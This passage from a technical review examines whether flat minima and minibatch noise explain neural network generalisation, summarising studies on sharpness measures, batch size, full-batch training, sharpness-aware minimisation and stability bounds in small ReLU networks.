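Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that a network can have the lowest sharpness among networks that fit the training data and still fail on every unseen input. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A two-layer ReLU network with biases can give each training input z its own hidden unit, max(0, z·x − (d − 1)), which equals 1 at z and 0 at every other input. This network only memorises the training set, yet no network that fits the data has a lower Hessian trace. Another network with the same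 trace makes no errors.

Whether all the flattest solutions generalise depends on the architecture. Wen and colleagues proved that they do when the network has no biases and is trained on somewhat more than d examples. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden activations, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions directly, still found ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must have determined which solution it reached.

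The best recent defence of flatness concerns only the flattest solutions. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study two-layer networks whose inputs are Gaussian and whose labels depend on a few directions of the input. They identify a class of bad solutions, whose first-layer weights point away from those directions. They prove that rescaling cannot bring these solutions close to the minimum trace. For ReLU networks, the trace of these solutions stays at least about √n times the minimum, or about 100 times for n = 10,000 examples. The paper also proves that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises, if label noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well.

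These results assume as many examples as input dimensions, which looks like too few in the ReLU case. With so few, a network can usually give each example its own hidden unit and reach the minimum trace, as network A does. The theorems are more plausible with several times as many examples as dimensions, which is closer to the condition Wen and colleagues needed.

Even where the theorems hold, they do not support ranking two ordinary trained networks by trace. Rescaling can raise the trace of a good network from its minimum of 2 to 200, and a bad network at its minimum of 100 would then look flatter. Vardhan and colleagues accept Dinh's point and agree that solutions with an arbitrary value of flatness may fail to generalise.

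## Does good generalisation need variation between batches?

The dispute over sharpness leaves open whether networks would generalise as well if every step used the whole training set. Answering this more practical question doesn't require an agreed measure of flatness.

One view is that minibatches mainly save computation. A batch of 12,800 examples takes 100 times as much computation as a batch of 128 but reduces the random error in the gradient estimate only tenfold, because the error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Many rough steps therefore usually lower the loss faster than a few accurate ones. If so, large-batch training would generalise equally well with enough steps and proper tuning. The opposite view is that the variation between batches itself improves test performance, even compared with a large-batch run that fits the training data better.

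### Confounds in the early comparisons

Changing the batch size usually changes much else as well. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Keskar and colleagues, one pass through the data gave about 195 updates at the small batch size and 10 at the large one. A learning rate that suits small batches is often too low for large ones. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over the batch, so changing the batch size changes the function the network computes during training.

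Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to separate these effects. They trained six image classifiers using SGD with momentum, at a small batch size (128, or 256 for one network) and at 4,096. They then made three cumulative changes to the large-batch training. First, they raised the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which is a factor of 5.7 for 4,096 against 128. Second, they computed the batch normalisation statistics over groups of 128 examples within each large batch, which they called ghost batch normalisation. Third, they trained for up to 32 times as many epochs, so that both batch sizes made the same number of updates. The table gives validation accuracy as each change is added.

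| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
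| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

With equal updates, the large batch did better in five of the six cases and 0.13 points worse in the other. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the number of updates. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, like that of a particle wandering over a random, hilly landscape, where crossing higher barriers takes exponentially longer. If wide minima generalise better and lie farther away, training needs many updates at a high learning rate to reach them. They also found that continuing at the high learning rate after validation error had stopped falling improved final accuracy.

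The experiment shows that a batch of 4,096 is not inherently worse, but it does not show that noise is unnecessary. One step adds noise of covariance η²C/b to the weights. Multiplying b by 32 and η by √32 leaves this unchanged, so over the same number of updates the large-batch run received about as much noise as the small-batch run, as Hoffer and colleagues intended. They got similar accuracy when they kept the learning rate unchanged and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number whose variance grew with the batch size. Dropout (switching off random units) and label noise, which do not reproduce the covariance of minibatch noise, did not help them close the gap between large and small batches.

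In *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Masters and Luschi (2018) compared batch sizes at a fixed number of epochs and recommended very small batches. They used SGD without momentum and tried a range of learning rates at every batch size. The best results came from batches of 32 or fewer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from 16 to 64 on ImageNet. A 32-layer network without batch normalisation learned CIFAR-10 only at batch sizes 2, 4 and 8. Larger batches also worked over a narrower range of the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/b).

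Their explanation is that smaller batches use fresher gradients, not that they find flatter minima. A batch of 256 computes all its gradients at the same weights, whereas eight batches of 32 let later gradients use weights that the earlier ones have improved. Over the 82 epochs of a CIFAR-10 run, a batch size of 4 gives about a million updates and a batch size of 1,024 gives about 4,000. The study is therefore good evidence about how best to use a fixed amount of computation, but it cannot show whether noise improves generalisation.

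### Tuning every batch size separately

For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. They tuned the learning rate, the momentum and any learning rate schedule separately for each batch size, usually with 100 trials, and counted how many steps the best trial needed to reach a fixed validation error.

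For every combination, doubling a small batch halved the number of steps, but further increases saved fewer and fewer steps until a larger batch saved none. Doubling stopped halving the steps at a batch size of 16 for some combinations and at 8,192 for others.

This pattern explains much of what Masters and Luschi saw. With a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps taken, so the larger batch can match the smaller one only if doubling also halves the number of steps needed. When Shallue and colleagues repeated part of that study on an eight-layer network, this held up to batch size 16 with plain SGD but up to 256 with momentum, which Masters and Luschi had not used.

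Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches never needed more training steps to reach a goal error, and they found no evidence that larger batches raise the error on new data. On two small image datasets, where they trained for up to 25 hours per trial, the differences in best validation error between batch sizes were too small to distinguish from chance. But counting steps to a goal error can miss an advantage of smaller batches that appears only at lower errors, and they generally chose goals that they could reach reliably.

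There was also an exception on ImageNet, where a 50-layer residual network could not reach 25% error with batches above 16,384 without label smoothing. This method trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. It lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones. A stronger penalty on large weights and Gaussian noise in the gradients did not work. Small batches were therefore preventing some overfitting in this network, which label smoothing could also prevent.

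### Equal updates and a lower training loss

Smith, Elsen and De made the strongest case that noise helps generalisation in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020). They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, using momentum and ghost batch normalisation over 64 examples. At each batch size they searched for the learning rate with the best test accuracy, training 15 networks per setting and averaging the results of the best 12. The table gives effective learning rates, η/(1 − m) for momentum m.

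| Batch size | Passes through the data | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 |

When the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, training loss fell by two thirds and test accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Too few updates cannot explain the drop in accuracy, since the large-batch network fitted the training data better. Training for too long cannot explain it either, because training with fewer updates at 16,384 did not raise accuracy. Very large batches also did worse in networks without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-100, and with an autoencoder and a recurrent language model.

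The explanation uses the noise scale η/b. Up to some batch size, one can keep η/b constant by raising η along with b. Beyond that, the learning rate reaches the stability limit set by curvature, and the noise scale has to fall. The table doesn't fit this account perfectly. The best learning rate at batch size 8,192 gave a quarter of the noise scale at 16,384, yet accuracy was 2.1 points higher. The noise scale may matter, but it doesn't by itself explain how these runs rank in accuracy.

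Smith and colleagues also held the batch size at 64 and lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold, as convex optimisation theory would predict, but the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy was constant beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. They took this as evidence for an ideal amount of noise early in training, which agrees with the finding of Yang and colleagues that networks settle into a valley early. But the batch size was fixed, so a high initial learning rate could also have helped by limiting sharpness or by strengthening the penalty in the modified loss.

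These results show that noise improves generalisation under a standard training recipe. Smith and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the architectures and learning rate schedule they used, and acknowledge that other schedules might work equally well with enough computation. They also kept the penalty on large weights the same at every batch size, although the ImageNet result with label smoothing suggests that large batches need more regularisation.

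### Training on the full batch

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues asked how well a network could do without batch noise, using training designed for that case. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. Their comparison run used SGD with batches of 128, momentum, a penalty on large weights and a learning rate that peaked at 0.1. They averaged each accuracy over five runs.

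| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer schedule, peak learning rate 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| Peak learning rate raised to 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

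The longer schedule raised the learning rate over 400 steps and then lowered it. The loss still spiked during training, because full-batch descent runs close to the edge of stability. Gradient clipping limits the effect of these spikes by shortening the gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.25, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate for that step.

The penalty is the extra term in the modified loss that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and added η/4 times the average squared length of the block gradients to the loss. The gradient of ½|g|² is Hg, where g is a block's gradient and H its Hessian. To avoid computing second derivatives, they moved the weights a tiny distance ε along g, measured the gradient again and used

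Hg ≈ [g(θ + εg) − g(θ)] / ε.

In one control, raising the peak learning rate to 0.8 without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, from 93.85% to 93.75%. In another, adding the penalty to ordinary SGD gave 95.81%, within noise of the 95.70% SGD reached without it. So the penalty gives full-batch training something that SGD already has, rather than improving training in general.

With the same settings, the method also worked on two deeper residual networks and a DenseNet, where full-batch training beat SGD by 0.3 to 0.4 points. On VGG-16 it needed looser clipping and ended half a point behind SGD.

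Every step still used freshly flipped and cropped images, which left one source of randomness, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the test on fixed data. With no augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, against 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD with a doubled learning rate. With ten altered copies of each image, fixed before training, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. Random sampling was therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10, though full-batch training took ten times as many passes through the data, plus the extra computation for the penalty.

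### What the gradient penalty replaces

Batches can vary without being sampled at random. Geiping and colleagues also ran SGD with the same batches in the same order in every epoch, so sampling added no randomness after the start, but the loss function still changed at every step. This run reached 95.25% accuracy, slightly below SGD with a random order, and most of the gap came from batch normalisation. With a normalisation method that doesn't depend on the batch, accuracy was 94.44% with a fixed order and 94.55% with a random order.

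The full-batch method also removes the changes from step to step, but its penalty, like the one in the modified loss, still includes the variance between blocks. This penalty directly encourages the network's gradients to agree across blocks. The third view says SGD does this implicitly, so the penalty can be read as a replacement for batch noise.

The runs without the penalty support the claim that batch variation is mostly unnecessary. A longer schedule and clipping closed 18.4 of the 20.3 points between full-batch training and SGD, and neither uses information about differences between batches. Batch normalisation still used fixed blocks of 128 images, however. Most of the original gap was therefore an optimisation problem. The remaining 1.85 points are still substantial, because closing them removes about 30% of the errors.

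It is unclear whether the variance part of the penalty closed the gaps. Smaller blocks make that part larger, and reducing the block size from 128 to 32 raised accuracy by 0.27 points at the lower learning rate and 0.14 at the higher one, which is weak evidence that it matters. The penalty also differed from SGD's. Its coefficient follows the learning rate, which peaked at 0.8 instead of 0.1, so it was up to eight times stronger than the formula implies for the SGD run. The experiment also doesn't show that flatness is irrelevant, because clipping and the penalty were both associated with a visibly wider valley in plots of the loss along a random direction.

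Adding noise to large-batch training can also improve generalisation if the noise has the right structure. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, strengthened SGD's noise without changing the learning rate or batch size, and found that large batches then generalised better than small ones. Geiping's 300-step full-batch run reached 75.42% accuracy without added noise, 61.41% with simple additive noise and 79.25% with multiplicative noise. Andreyev and Beneventano likewise found that only noise resembling that of real batches kept sharpness low. The CIFAR-10 experiments show that other methods can improve large-batch training too.

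### Seeing each example once

All of these image experiments pass through the same training set many times, whereas large language models mostly see each piece of text once. When every batch is a fresh sample, the average minibatch gradient is the gradient of the expected loss on new data, so SGD descends the test loss directly, and a larger batch only makes the gradient estimate more accurate. On later passes, the weights already depend on the examples, so the gradient partly points towards fitting their accidental features. A larger batch then gives a more accurate estimate of the training gradient, and following that gradient may lead to overfitting.

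Because the loss has many valleys, noise could still help in a single pass by steering the weights to a better one. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this with a residual network on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10) and a convolutional network on ImageNet. They also tested GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text. They then trained the same networks with repeated passes over subsets of 50,000 images, 128,000 images and about 100 million tokens, respectively. They plotted test loss against the number of updates, which separates the effect of noise from the amount of computation.

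When training made repeated passes over the data, large batches performed better at first, but small batches eventually overtook them. In single-pass training, the larger batch performed better at every step. The ImageNet test only approximated single-pass training, since it used ten passes with augmentation.

Vyas and colleagues then asked whether noisy runs follow a worse path or the same path less accurately. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped quickly, then followed a time-shifted version of the curve from a run that had used 512 throughout. The residual network behaved the same way. Switching from large to small batches raised the loss immediately.

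Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions, measuring distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For example, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.2 apart. After the switch, the small-batch network was about as far from a large-batch network with the same loss as two large-batch networks with different random starts were from each other. They call the shared route the "golden path" and conclude that batch noise makes progress along it less accurate without changing its direction.

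This is good evidence that noise gave no lasting advantage in these models. The accompanying theorem is less informative because it assumes a quadratic loss, so noise cannot move training to a flatter region. The finding also concerns loss and predictions, not curvature. Zhou and colleagues found wider basins with smaller batches late in language-model training, and both results can be true if functions in the wider basins perform about as well as those in narrower ones. Vyas and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights could improve single-pass training. Some regularisation can therefore help even when there is no training set to overfit, so the result for noise was not inevitable.

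### Batch size in recent language models

Work on language models since 2025 mostly treats batch size as a question of training efficiency. Wang and colleagues, for example, saw the same rapid catch-up after a switch to large batches. Researchers usually choose a batch size using the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) notes that researchers often estimate this point from a bend in a plot of steps against batch size, and that it is hard to define formally.

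The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) trained a language model with 320 million parameters on C4. Muon generally reached the target loss in fewer steps and with fewer gradient computations than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but the difference shrank at the largest batch sizes.

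*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon had an advantage at large batches in much bigger models, including one with 30 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens. The batches were two and three times the size used for the AdamW baseline. When the batch size rose gradually early in training, Muon reached a lower final training loss than AdamW and did better on later evaluations. Large batches evidently did not prevent good performance on new tasks, but the comparison changed both the optimiser and the batch size, so it does not isolate the effect of noise.

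*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) finds that the ranking of optimisers for language models changes with batch size even after extensive tuning. Its theory uses a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. In directions where curvature is high relative to the noise, the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. Where noise dominates, it should grow with the square root of the batch size. After a 16-fold increase in batch size, some directions need a learning rate 16 times higher and others only four times higher, and a single learning rate cannot provide both.

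The paper tested this by enlarging the batch 16-fold partway through training while keeping small-batch updates in the sharpest 0.001% of directions (1,000 directions in a model with 100 million weights). Over the next 8% of training, the small-batch updates closed up to 59.5% of the loss gap caused by the larger batch, whereas using the same number of random directions barely helped. The natural explanation is that sharp directions need frequent updates, which fits the computational view. But batch noise also restrains curvature in the sharpest directions, so the result does not rule out a useful role for noise.

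### Experiments that would separate the positions

For single-pass training, the evidence favours the computational position, at least for loss on similar data. For repeated passes over a modest dataset with standard settings, batch noise improves test accuracy, though on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only when batches grew beyond several thousand examples. In the image classifiers researchers have tested, extra regularisation can replace the noise. Language models trained repeatedly on the same data, as in fine-tuning on a small collection of text, fall between these cases, and the single-pass results do not settle how noise affects them.

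A decisive experiment on CIFAR-10 would use fixed images, a normalisation method that ignores the batch, and equal tuning of every setting, including the penalty on large weights. It would compare SGD with four kinds of full-batch training:

- with clipping and a long schedule only;
- with a penalty on the full gradient added;
- with a penalty on only the variance between batches added;
- with random weights on the examples, which imitate batch noise.

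If minibatches only save computation, the plain full-batch run should match SGD. If SGD helps by keeping all gradients small, the penalty on the full gradient should be enough. If the variance penalty alone worked, that would mean variation between batches matters but randomness does not. If only the random weights worked, noise would have an effect that neither penalty captures. Geiping and colleagues combined the two penalties, so we cannot tell these cases apart from their results.

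An experiment could test the difference between single and repeated passes by fixing the number of updates and varying the number of distinct examples. Vyas and colleagues compared five million images with 50,000. Training on datasets of intermediate size would show how many times the examples must be repeated before small batches gain an advantage, and whether explicit regularisation removes that advantage at every size.

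## Do flatter solutions have lower test error?

When variation between batches improves test accuracy, flatness need not be the reason. Researchers have looked for a link between flatness and test error in three ways. Some train many networks and check whether the flatter ones generalise better. Others change the training procedure to find flatter solutions and check whether accuracy improves. Theorists try to prove, for simple models, that flat solutions must generalise.

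### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, so that the networks fitted the training data about equally well. They computed 40 measures for each network and tested how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

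They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average over all pairs, so random guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

One of the most successful measures was close to the sharpness that Keskar and colleagues used. It is the inverse of how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error passes 10%. Its τ was 0.484, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. A version that did not account for the size of the weights had a τ of 0.400. Many measures based on the norms of the weights did badly, and a well-known one built from the layers' largest singular values had a τ of −0.537.

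A single influential setting can produce a high τ. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would reach 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The table compares sharpness with two alternatives. One ranks the networks by the setting that differs, using common beliefs such as that smaller batches generalise better. The other uses the variance of the minibatch gradient at the end of training.

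| Setting that varies | Sharpness, relative to weight size | The setting itself | Final gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (32, 64 or 128) | 0.570 | 0.652 | 0.452 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 | 0.427 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.741 | 0.735 | 0.432 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 | 0.119 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.141 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 | 0.230 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 | 0.245 |

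For batch size, learning rate and the penalty on large weights, sharpness predicted the generalisation gap about as well as the setting itself. A smaller batch might improve generalisation by leading to a flatter minimum, or it might flatten the minimum and improve generalisation separately. Dropout shows that a setting can improve generalisation separately from sharpness, since more dropout almost always reduced the gap but sharpness hardly tracked the improvement. Gradient variance had a positive coefficient for every setting, as the third view would predict, but the same two explanations apply to it.

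Jiang and colleagues tried to tell the explanations apart by testing how much a measure reveals about the generalisation gap once some of the settings are known. Whichever two settings they fixed, sharpness still carried at least 0.054 of the information about which network had the larger gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the highest figure for any of their measures. But five settings could still vary, and that information may have come from them. The range of batch sizes was also narrow, so the study provides little evidence about batches of several thousand.

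Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to the averaging. A measure that is right in every run of 90% of the comparisons and wrong in every run of the other 10% has an average error of only 10%, but it fails to explain generalisation in a tenth of the cases. They therefore scored each measure by its worst case. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and training set sizes, and compared settings that differed in one respect, with ten runs of each. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance.

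Across 24 measures and 1.6 million pairwise comparisons, every measure had at least one case in which it always predicted the wrong direction. For example, one flatness measure worked well when the depth increased from three to four but failed completely when it increased from four to five. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data.

A worst-case score is harsh because a single failure among thousands of comparisons gives the lowest mark. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they used the failures to find where each measure fails. Their result rules out flatness as a complete explanation of generalisation, but flatness may still matter in particular settings. They did not vary the batch size. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

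### When the correlation disappears or reverses

Both of these studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They measured adaptive sharpness, which rescaling the weights does not change, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They tested whether flatter networks tend to generalise better, or at least whether the very flattest ones do.

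Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on whether the networks' outputs were normalised. Where it was negative, flatter networks tended to have higher test error.

They also examined 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. They performed almost identically on ordinary test data, but their error on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between this error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04. The comparison is unusually clean because the copies shared all training settings that could have affected both sharpness and error.

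The third group consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on a very large collection of images. Nearly all of these versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter networks were consistently less accurate on unusual images, such as sketches. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. High learning rates gave flatter solutions but also caused larger changes to the pre-trained features that made the model robust. A high learning rate often improves accuracy when training from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together, but it can reduce accuracy when fine-tuning a good model, so accuracy falls as flatness rises. This pattern would be expected if flatness mostly reflects the learning rate.

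One objection to the ImageNet results is that the models had not fitted their training data. Away from a minimum, the worst rise in loss nearby depends mainly on the slope, so the measure may not have captured curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks that shared the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

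"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" uses a simple model to explain why no single measure of sharpness could work everywhere. The model is linear, and each coefficient is the product of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. Both equal 1 for the solution (1, 0, 0, 0). For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average-case sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5, so this solution is sharper by the first measure and flatter by the second. If the true model uses only a few inputs, average-case sharpness is lower for the better solution, and if it uses all of them equally, worst-case sharpness is. These formulas are exact only for special data that a single β fits perfectly. But in 200 such models trained on a problem with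 few relevant inputs, the formula for average-case sharpness held approximately, and average-case sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

### Training for flatness

An intervention avoids some of these problems because the experimenter chooses which networks to make flatter. Rescaling the weights changes sharpness without changing test error, so the raw sharpness value cannot itself cause good generalisation. Experiments therefore have to test whether training methods that lead to flat regions also lower test error.

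The best-known such method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Instead of the loss at the current weights θ, SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with |ε| ≤ ρ.

Finding this maximum exactly at every update would take too much computation, so SAM approximates the loss as linear. Each update has four steps.

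1. Compute the minibatch gradient g at θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + ε, where ε = ρg/|g|. This is the worst point in the ball if the loss is a straight slope.
3. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch loss at θ + ε.
4. Go back to θ and use this second gradient in an ordinary SGD or Adam step.

SAM therefore computes two gradients per update. In a one-weight valley with curvature h, the second gradient is not zero even at the bottom, so the weight ends up bouncing between two points, each at a distance ηhρ/(2 − ηh) from the bottom. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this distance is 0.05 when h = 10 and 0.0026 when h = 1. The bouncing raises the loss by 0.0125 in the first valley and by about 0.0000035 in the second. As in the cycle that Damian and colleagues described, large swings across a valley push the weights towards its flatter parts.

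Foret and colleagues found that SAM improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks, with record results on some of them. It was also about as robust to wrong training labels as the best methods designed for that purpose. These results are good evidence that SAM works, but weaker evidence about why it works.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, point out that SAM, as used in practice, does not directly penalise curvature. To first order, the worst rise in loss within distance ρ of the current weights is ρ|∇L|, so SAM mainly penalises the length of the gradient. Geiping and colleagues replaced batch noise with a penalty that also acts on gradients, and SAM may help for the same reason as that penalty.

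Kaur and colleagues then looked for interventions that separate sharpness from accuracy. Most of their experiments used a VGG network without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. They compared batches of 100 with batches of 5,000.

| Change to training | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch size 100 | Falls | Rises |
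| Higher learning rate, batch size 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| SAM with a larger ρ, batch size 100 | Falls | Rises |
| SAM with a larger ρ, batch size 5,000 | Falls | Does not improve, sometimes drops slightly |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together, batches of 100 to 500 | Falls | About the same |
| Dropout raised from 0.1 to 0.7 (Fashion-MNIST, batch size 100) | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | About the same | Higher at high learning rates, lower at low ones |

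With batches of 100, changes to training that flatten the solution also improve accuracy, as the flat-minima account predicts. With batches of 5,000, the same changes still flatten the solution but no longer improve accuracy. Some small-batch runs were also much more accurate than large-batch runs that ended with similar sharpness. When Kaur and colleagues kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, sharpness changed but accuracy hardly did. This supports the noise scale as a predictor of accuracy, and is evidence against the idea that the noise scale affects accuracy by setting the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

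SAM's effect may depend on batch size because SAM penalises the gradient of each batch separately. This penalty includes the variation between batches when the batch size is 100, but very little of it when the batch size is 5,000. The explanation fits less well for networks with batch normalisation, where SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes.

These experiments show that a lower top eigenvalue is not enough to improve accuracy. Flatness may still help, since each intervention also changes other things. Heavy dropout, for instance, could discard enough information to outweigh any benefit from flatness. Kaur and colleagues also say that their conclusion about the top eigenvalue may not hold for other measures, such as the trace.

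The theorems of Wen and colleagues, introduced with the fourth view, support the same conclusion. In two kinds of network, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Sharpness-minimising algorithms found solutions that generalise well in one kind but not in the other. Their success must come from something besides the sharpness of the final solution, such as the path they take during training.

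*Do Sharpness-Based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (Hassan, Vakanski and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with five methods that minimise sharpness, SAM and four of its successors, on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays and slides of colon tissue. SAM found flatter solutions than Adam and improved generalisation in all four networks tested, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Adaptive SAM, which corrects for the scale of the weights, helped the convolutional networks but not the transformers, and the other three methods gave inconsistent results. This suggests that flatness may not be the whole reason for SAM's gains, since one would then expect a method with a better measure of flatness to do at least as well.

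In language-model pre-training, a less flat solution can even be better, as with the late batch-size increases that Zhou and colleagues studied. A model that sees each text only once has a small generalisation gap, so flatness can do little to reduce it.

### Why stable minima cannot overfit in a small network

Flatness can be proved to limit test error, whatever training method produced the solution. The clearest case is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single input x, whose output is a sum of terms a·max(0, wx + b). Each hidden unit adds a kink at some point t, where the slope of the output changes by s = |aw|. Fitting a noisy label requires a narrow spike in the output, which requires large kinks.

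Large kinks make the minimum sharp. Suppose the network fits every example and the loss is half the squared error, so the Hessian is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where f is the output. For inputs where the unit is active, the output's derivative with respect to b is a, and its derivative with respect to the outer weight a has size |w(x − t)|. The squares of these two numbers add up to at least 2s|x − t|. The largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two block is at least half its trace, so averaging over the training set gives

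s × A ≤ sharpness ≤ 2/η.

Here A is the average distance of the training inputs from the kink on the unit's active side, counting inactive inputs as zero. The second inequality is the stability limit for gradient descent. Rescaling the weights does not change the product aw, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to this argument.

Suppose 100 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a kink near 0, A is about 0.25, so with a learning rate of 0.5 a single unit can add a kink of at most 16. If several units share the kink, some active to its left and some to its right, the total is at most 32. Neighbouring inputs are about 0.02 apart, so to fit a label that is wrong by 1, the function must rise and fall with a slope of 50, which requires kinks of 50, 100 and 50. Gradient descent with this learning rate therefore cannot settle at a solution that fits a wrong label near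 0. The limit is much weaker near the ends of the interval, because few inputs lie beyond the kink. At t = 0.9, a unit active to the right could add a kink of 1,600.

In 2024, Qiao and others proved a much more general result of this kind, covering noisy labels and networks that do not fit the data perfectly. With squared loss and one input variable, flat solutions cannot overfit. The theorem supports a causal claim because it applies to every flat solution, not just those in a sample. It does not show that SGD with small batches does better than gradient descent, since the same learning rate limits both methods.

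### Logistic loss

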